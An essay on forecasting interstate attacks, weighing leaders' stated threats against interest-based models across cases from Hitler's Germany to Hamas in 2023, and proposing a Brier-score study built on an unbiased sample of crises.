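The invasion of Ukraine cannot show by itself whether forecasters should usually trust a leader's stated ideas. Other crises can help, but people tend to remember the leaders who carried out their threats and forget those who did not. Suppose 100 leaders announce that they will take a neighbour's territory, and ten of them try. If people remember nine of those ten and only five of the other 90, leaders will seem to act on such threats 64% of the time (nine of 14) rather than 10%.

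Forecasts based on interests have the opposite problem. Governments hold inquiries and historians write books when a forecast of peace fails, but hardly anyone remembers the forecasts that succeed. Sherman Kent (1964), in *A Crucial Estimate Relived*, wrote that American intelligence estimates had correctly predicted how other governments would behave in "hundreds of cases". Kent ran the CIA board that drafted the estimates, and he was defending it after a famous mistake. He did not list the successes, so his claim can't be used to calculate a success rate.

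### Hitler's stated aims

Sir Horace Rumbold, the British ambassador in Berlin, took Hitler's stated aims seriously within three months of his coming to power. The Holocaust Encyclopedia's *Rumbold Dispatch* describes the report he sent to London on 26 April 1933. Rumbold checked *Mein Kampf*, published in 1925, against Hitler's first months of government and treated it as the template for what Hitler had done so far. He warned his government not to trust Hitler's assurances of peace or assume that his views had softened. He thought Hitler still meant to rearm Germany and undo the Treaty of Versailles, so "the outlook for Europe is far from peaceful". War began in September 1939.

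The treaty had limited Germany to an army of 100,000 men, so an interest-based forecaster in 1933 could reasonably, and correctly, have expected Hitler to avoid war for several years. Someone who put the chance of war at 5% in every year from 1933 to 1939 would have given no warning of the war, but would have an average Brier score of 0.13, against 0.25 for someone who always said 50% (lower is better). Rumbold's despatch was useful for deciding whether Britain should rearm, but year-by-year scores do not measure that usefulness.

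### Missiles in Cuba, 1962

On 19 September 1962, American intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put long-range missiles in Cuba. The CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962) argued that Moscow valued Cuba mainly for political reasons and was sending weapons to protect Fidel Castro's government. A missile base would have required Moscow to accept far more risk than it had before. The State Department's *Telegram 77871 from McCone, September 18* gives the danger of American intervention as the main reason. On 14 October an American spy plane photographed the missile sites.

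Believing Soviet statements would not have helped, because Moscow publicly denied on 11 September that it needed to place such weapons abroad. There was little other evidence. The CIA's inspector general later reviewed more than a thousand reports from observers in Cuba and found eight that could be related to the missiles. Kent thought at most three should have caused alarm, and none had arrived by the time his board finished the estimate. The CIA's director, John McCone, did feel that missiles were on the way.

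Kent explained that "we could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake". The analysts had correctly predicted how angrily the United States would react, and they assumed that Khrushchev had predicted it too, the same error many experts made about Putin sixty years later.

Kent also noted that analysts forecasting a foreign leader's choice assume he is sane, has to discuss the decision with others, knows his country's traditional interests and is well informed. Forecasters could check these assumptions before a crisis. In early 2022, a forecaster who did so would have seen that Putin might be badly informed and that nobody around him could easily restrain him.

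Kent did not think that studying a leader's ideology was enough to predict his decisions. He recalls an exercise in which an intelligence service had its officers and some former communists play the Soviet leadership. They soon produced perfectly Marxist solutions that neither Stalin nor Khrushchev would have considered. This is one anecdote from a sceptic, but it suggests that people can know a leader's doctrine well and still fail to predict what he will do.

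Predicting the worst every time would have avoided the surprise. Kent rejected that approach because readers would either stop listening or panic and make a bad decision.

### Sadat's limited war, 1973

Israel expected Egypt to avoid a war that it could not win. On 24 April 1973, the head of Israeli military intelligence, Eli Zeira, told the government that Egypt knew it was weaker and so was very unlikely to open fire in May. INSS's *The Roots of the “Preconception” before the Yom Kippur War*, which quotes him, adds that Israeli leaders expected the Soviet Union to restrain Egypt. An Israeli commission of inquiry later blamed military intelligence's more specific assumption that Egypt would not fight until it had Scud missiles and long-range aircraft that could destroy Israel's air force (The Wilson Quarterly, 2014). Zeira was right about May, but Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October.

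Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, had threatened war so often that few people believed him. He called 1971 "the Year of Decision" but did not attack, and he made more threats in 1972. By 1973, Israeli analysts thought he was bluffing, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Israel Military Intelligence*. In the State Department's *Telegram From the U.S. Interests Section in Cairo*, American diplomats reported that he had told senior visitors he would attack in June or July 1973. They thought he mainly wanted Washington to put more effort into diplomacy. Henry Kissinger, then President Nixon's national security adviser, later said that Sadat was always making "terrible threats, which he never implemented", according to The Cairo Review's *Miscalculations and Legacies*.

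Anyone who believed all of these threats would have been wrong repeatedly before being right in October. It was therefore sensible to discount them, but not to treat the risk of war as almost zero, because a leader who has made empty threats may still go to war later if his other options fail.

American analysts came close to understanding this. The CIA's *Possible Egyptian-Israeli Hostilities* (17 May 1973) judged a substantial war unlikely in the next few weeks, but said the danger would probably rise if a United Nations debate and a Soviet-American summit in June brought Sadat nothing useful. It recognised that Egypt might fight for diplomatic reasons, knowing that it would suffer militarily. But it expected any fighting that year to be limited to actions like commando raids or artillery fire, followed by heavy Israeli retaliation, and thought Egypt could not hold any part of the Sinai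 peninsula. In October the Egyptian army crossed the Suez Canal in force and held ground in Sinai.

Two weeks after that estimate, the State Department's intelligence bureau attributed much the same motive to Sadat and concluded that war was likely. In a memo of 31 May, it called war by autumn a "better than even bet" and expected Sadat to start it to make the great powers intervene and help him recover the Sinai (National Security Archive, 2013). Roger Merrick, who wrote the memo, later explained that Sadat had run out of political alternatives and already had his forces in place. Other agencies disagreed. On 5 October, the day before the attack, the CIA still reported in a bulletin that Egypt's activities did not look like preparations for an offensive (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2013).

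The analysts who were wrong had mostly misunderstood what Sadat would count as success. Suppose recovering the Sinai is worth 100 to him and a defeat that changes nothing is worth minus 50. If he can recover it only by beating Israel, and has a 10% chance of doing so, the expected utility of war is 10 minus 45, or minus 35. If a limited attack has a 50% chance of bringing in the great powers and getting the land back through talks, the expected utility is 50 minus 25, or 25. So Sadat could have agreed with the Israelis about the military balance and still had good reason to attack.

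*The Illusion of Defeat*, a US Army study by Meek, describes how Sadat fought for such limited aims. Israel agreed to return the Sinai in the peace treaty of 1979. The war therefore served his interests, and the forecast failed because it used the wrong model of those interests. Forecasters could have foreseen the attack without assuming that he was irrational. Penney's *President Nixon and the Role of Intelligence in the 1973 Arab-Israeli War* reports that CIA analysts had considered that he might start a war he knew he would lose, but doubted that he would.

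Kissinger thought Sadat also had a psychological motive, which was to restore Egypt's self-respect. He wrote that "our definition of rationality" had not taken seriously the idea of fighting an unwinnable war for that purpose. Marginal Revolution's *Rationality and war* (2005) quotes the passage from a history by Abraham Rabinovich.

### Kuwait, 1990

Less than a year before Iraq invaded Kuwait, the CIA told President George H. W. Bush that Iraq would leave its neighbours alone for at least two or three years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why the U.S. Didn’t Know*. Iraq had just come out of a ruinous eight-year war with Iran. In July 1990, Saddam Hussein accused Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates of robbing Iraq by producing too much oil, and threatened "effective action to put things right". By 25 July he had over 100,000 troops on the border, according to Al-Monitor (2015).

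Most governments thought Saddam Hussein was trying to extort money from Kuwait. On 31 July 1990, the leaders of Jordan and Egypt assured Washington that his threats were bluster. Iraq invaded two days later and took the whole country. James Baker, then US secretary of state, later wrote that "no realistic calculation of his interests" could have predicted a full-scale invasion.

Mitzel (1997), a US Air Force officer, argues in *When Will We Listen?* that Saddam's speeches and the Iraqi press should have made the invasion of Kuwait look nearly certain by 17 July. On that day Iraqi media carried a speech and a letter to the Arab League that accused Kuwait of economic warfare and of stealing Iraqi territory. But Mitzel chose a small sample of statements after he knew which country Iraq had invaded. The most violent threat in that sample was Saddam's promise in April to "make fire eat up half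 of Israel" if it attacked Iraq, so someone reading the speeches at the time might well have expected a war with Israel rather than Kuwait.

Charles Allen, the CIA officer responsible for warning, did predict the invasion about a week ahead. He had helped write the CIA's mistaken bulletin about Egypt seventeen years earlier. He told Mitzel that the speeches had not been a defining part of his analysis. He relied on images of Iraqi preparations, which showed far more troops than Saddam needed to seize the disputed oilfield. According to an official chronology (GulfLINK, 1996), US intelligence also warned the Bush administration on 27 or 28 July that Iraq might invade. As in Ukraine, the troops on the border were a better guide to timing than anything the leader had said.

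Saddam's words do help explain his motive. Chardell (2023), in the *Texas National Security Review*, argues that he genuinely feared that the United States and Israel would use the Soviet Union's decline to destabilise his regime. When Kuwait kept overproducing oil, Iraqi leaders concluded that its royal family was part of the plot. Baker's calculation left out this belief. Saddam had described the threat from the United States and Israel in a public speech in February, and captured recordings of his meetings suggest that his public and private views largely matched. A forecaster could therefore have learned from the speech what Saddam feared, but not that he would respond by invading Kuwait.

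### Hamas before October 2023

Israeli intelligence had obtained Hamas's plan for a large attack years before the group carried one out. Shin Bet, the domestic security agency, learned of a plan as early as 2018 but did not think it realistic, according to an inquiry reported by Michigan Public (2025). Military intelligence obtained a plan called "Jericho Wall" in 2022 and also dismissed it. JNS's *IDF presents internal probes of Oct 7 failures* explains that the army believed it had deterred Hamas in eleven days of fighting in May 2021.

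This belief was part of a wider view of Hamas's interests, which *Israel and the Politics of Intelligence Failure on 7 October* (Jones and Pinfold, 2025) traces partly to Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's policy. Israel allowed Hamas to govern Gaza and receive money from Qatar, and expected it to value calm in return. In 2019 Herzi Halevi, who later became chief of staff, said that Hamas was moving towards "an arrangement and calm". In the summer of 2023, soldiers watching the border cameras reported that Hamas fighters were practising attacks on mock tanks and border posts. Senior officers thought the exercises were meant to keep up skills and morale. On 7 October Hamas broke through the border fence, killed about 1,200 people and abducted 251.

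Hamas had called for Israel's destruction for decades, so its public statements gave no hint of when it would attack. Jones and Pinfold think Hamas members probably knew that Israel was listening to their calls and said what the listeners expected to hear, so their private statements may have been misleading too. A leader's private statements are better evidence than his speeches only if he believes they are private.

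The attack plan should have counted for more than either, because by the summer of 2023 Israel had both the plan and reports of training that matched it. Armed groups write plans that they never use, and an Israeli army inquiry described by DW found that Hamas had considered carrying out this one in May 2021 but did not. Still, an army review committee concluded that professional analysis of the available intelligence could have led to an alert, Israel National News reports.

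### Threats that did not lead to war

Khrushchev twice set a deadline for the Western powers to accept new terms in Berlin, and he enforced neither. After the ultimatum of 1958 lapsed, he demanded a settlement by the end of 1961, and President Kennedy asked Congress for more troops and the power to call up reservists. Khrushchev dropped the second deadline in October 1961. Someone who thought that neither side would risk nuclear war over the city would have predicted that he would back down, though perhaps not that East Germany would start building a wall that August. His retreats also fitted the belief that Soviet leaders were cautious, which misled American analysts about Cuba a year later.

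North Korea has threatened war many times since the armistice of 1953. In March 2013 it threatened the United States with a pre-emptive nuclear strike and declared the armistice void. The White House said in early April that it saw no large-scale mobilisation, and no war followed. In January 2024 two experienced American specialists, Robert Carlin and Siegfried Hecker, wrote on the website 38 North that they believed Kim Jong Un had made a strategic decision to go to war. They based this on changes in official North Korean statements. Kim had not attacked South Korea by early December 2026, but the forecast can never quite be proved wrong because it gave no deadline.

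China has long said that it may use force to bring Taiwan under its control, and in 2005 it passed a law providing for "non-peaceful means". In March 2021 Admiral Philip Davidson, then the senior American commander in the Pacific, told senators that China might try to take the island within six years. William Burns, as CIA director, said in 2023 that President Xi Jinping had told his army to be ready by 2027 to invade, but that this did not mean he had decided to do so. China had not invaded by early December 2026, but a long delay does not show that a leader never meant what he said, since Hitler went to war 14 years after publishing *Mein Kampf*.

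A leader may not carry out a threat in one decade but do so in the next. Netanyahu had warned for years that Israel might attack Iran's nuclear sites. In February 2012 a Washington Post columnist reported that Leon Panetta, the US defence secretary, saw a strong likelihood of an Israeli attack that spring. Israel did not attack. In February 2025 the Post reported that American intelligence expected Israel to strike by the middle of the year, and Israel attacked on 13 June.

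Netanyahu's stated view of Iran had changed little between 2012 and 2025, so his threats alone gave no reason to expect war in 2025 rather than in 2012. But Israel's likely losses from attacking Iran had fallen, because in autumn 2024 it had crippled Hezbollah, Iran's most powerful ally on Israel's border, and damaged Iran's air defences. A forecaster who combined Netanyahu's aims with these military changes would have had good reason in early 2025 to raise his estimate of the chance of war.

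### What a fair sample would look like

The table compares what a forecaster might have inferred from each kind of evidence before the outcome was known.

| Case | What interests seemed to imply | What words and character seemed to imply | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany from 1933 | No war while the army was weak | War at some point, despite assurances of peace | War in 1939 |
| Berlin, 1958–61 | No war over the city | Soviet action at each deadline | Both deadlines lapsed, and East Germany built a wall |
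| Cuba, 1962 | No missiles, because of the risk | No missiles, given Moscow's denial and past caution | Missiles |
| Egypt, 1973 | No war it could not win, or a limited war to restart diplomacy | War, but Sadat had made empty threats before | A limited war |
| Kuwait, 1990 | Threats to extract money | Action against Kuwait, or perhaps Israel | Full invasion |
| North Korea, 2013 and 2024 | No war it would lose | War | No war by December 2026 |
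| Taiwan, 2021 onwards | No invasion while the risk was high | Possible use of force, with no date | No invasion by December 2026 |
| Hamas, 2023 | Calm, so that it could govern Gaza | Lasting hostility, with no date | A large attack |
| Israel and Iran, 2012 | An attack would be risky | An attack | No attack |
| Israel and Iran, 2025 | A chance to attack while Iran was weak | An attack | An attack |

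The table contains selected, well-known cases, many of them famous because somebody was surprised, so counting the rows each approach got right would not give an accuracy rate. The middle columns also simplify what people thought at the time, and hindsight may make those summaries unfair.

To measure accuracy, researchers would have to choose crises by a rule that does not depend on how they ended. They could start with a list of 210 threats made between 1918 and 2001, described in the Arms Control Association's *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*. In each, a state demanded a change to the status quo and backed the demand with a threat of force. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, who used the list to study nuclear weapons, counted a threat as successful if the other state complied without the threatener having to use force. A study of forecasting would have to divide the unsuccessful threats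 into those that led to war and those the threatener abandoned.

The list would also need additions, because it leaves out Hamas, which is not a state, and books like *Mein Kampf*, which are not demands with a threat attached. Researchers would have to include unannounced attacks, along with years in which a hostile leader had the means to attack and did not. Otherwise they could not tell whether threats make war more likely.

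For each case, forecasters would receive only the information available on a fixed date, ideally during a live crisis so that they could not already know the outcome. One group would estimate the chance of war within a set period from the parties' interests and military strength. A second group would also receive the leader's speeches and a profile of him. Researchers would then compare the two groups' Brier scores with each other and with that of a forecast based only on how often such crises end in war.

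The sample would have to be large. Suppose the second group's average score is better by 0.02, and the difference between the groups varies across crises with a standard deviation of 0.2. Researchers would then need about 400 separate crises to be reasonably sure that the difference was not due to luck.

Some outcomes would still be hard to classify, because acting on a warning can prevent the war. In 1961 Britain feared that Iraq would invade Kuwait and sent troops to Kuwait. Iraq did not invade. Mitzel counts this as a correct assessment of the danger, but it may have been a false alarm. Researchers would have to record whether anyone acted on each warning, and check whether their results changed when they left out the cases where someone did.
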